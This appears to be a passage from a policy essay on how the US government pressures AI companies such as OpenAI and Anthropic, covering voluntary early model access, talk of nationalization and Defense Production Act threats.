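AI developers look more like the American banks. OpenAI could shelve a project in Britain with little harm, but it would struggle to replace American chips, capital and customers all at once. Its conduct over GPT-5.6 fits that of a company that gives in early. The Cairo Review similarly reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to their models, although the executive order makes it voluntary. A bill drafted by Senator Marsha Blackburn even mentions "potential nationalization" of the most advanced systems. Such language can influence companies whether or not Congress passes the bill.

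Threats fail when the government demands too much or the threat is hard to believe. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to exclude Anthropic and to compel it under the Defense Production Act, but the company still refused. It considered the two uses unacceptable, could do without the Pentagon's money, and had a fair chance in court. In June, the government asked OpenAI for a delay of a few weeks, having just shown what it could do to a competitor. Stopping every large training run would be a far larger demand, and investors might doubt that a president who rescued Nvidia's share price would carry out such a threat.
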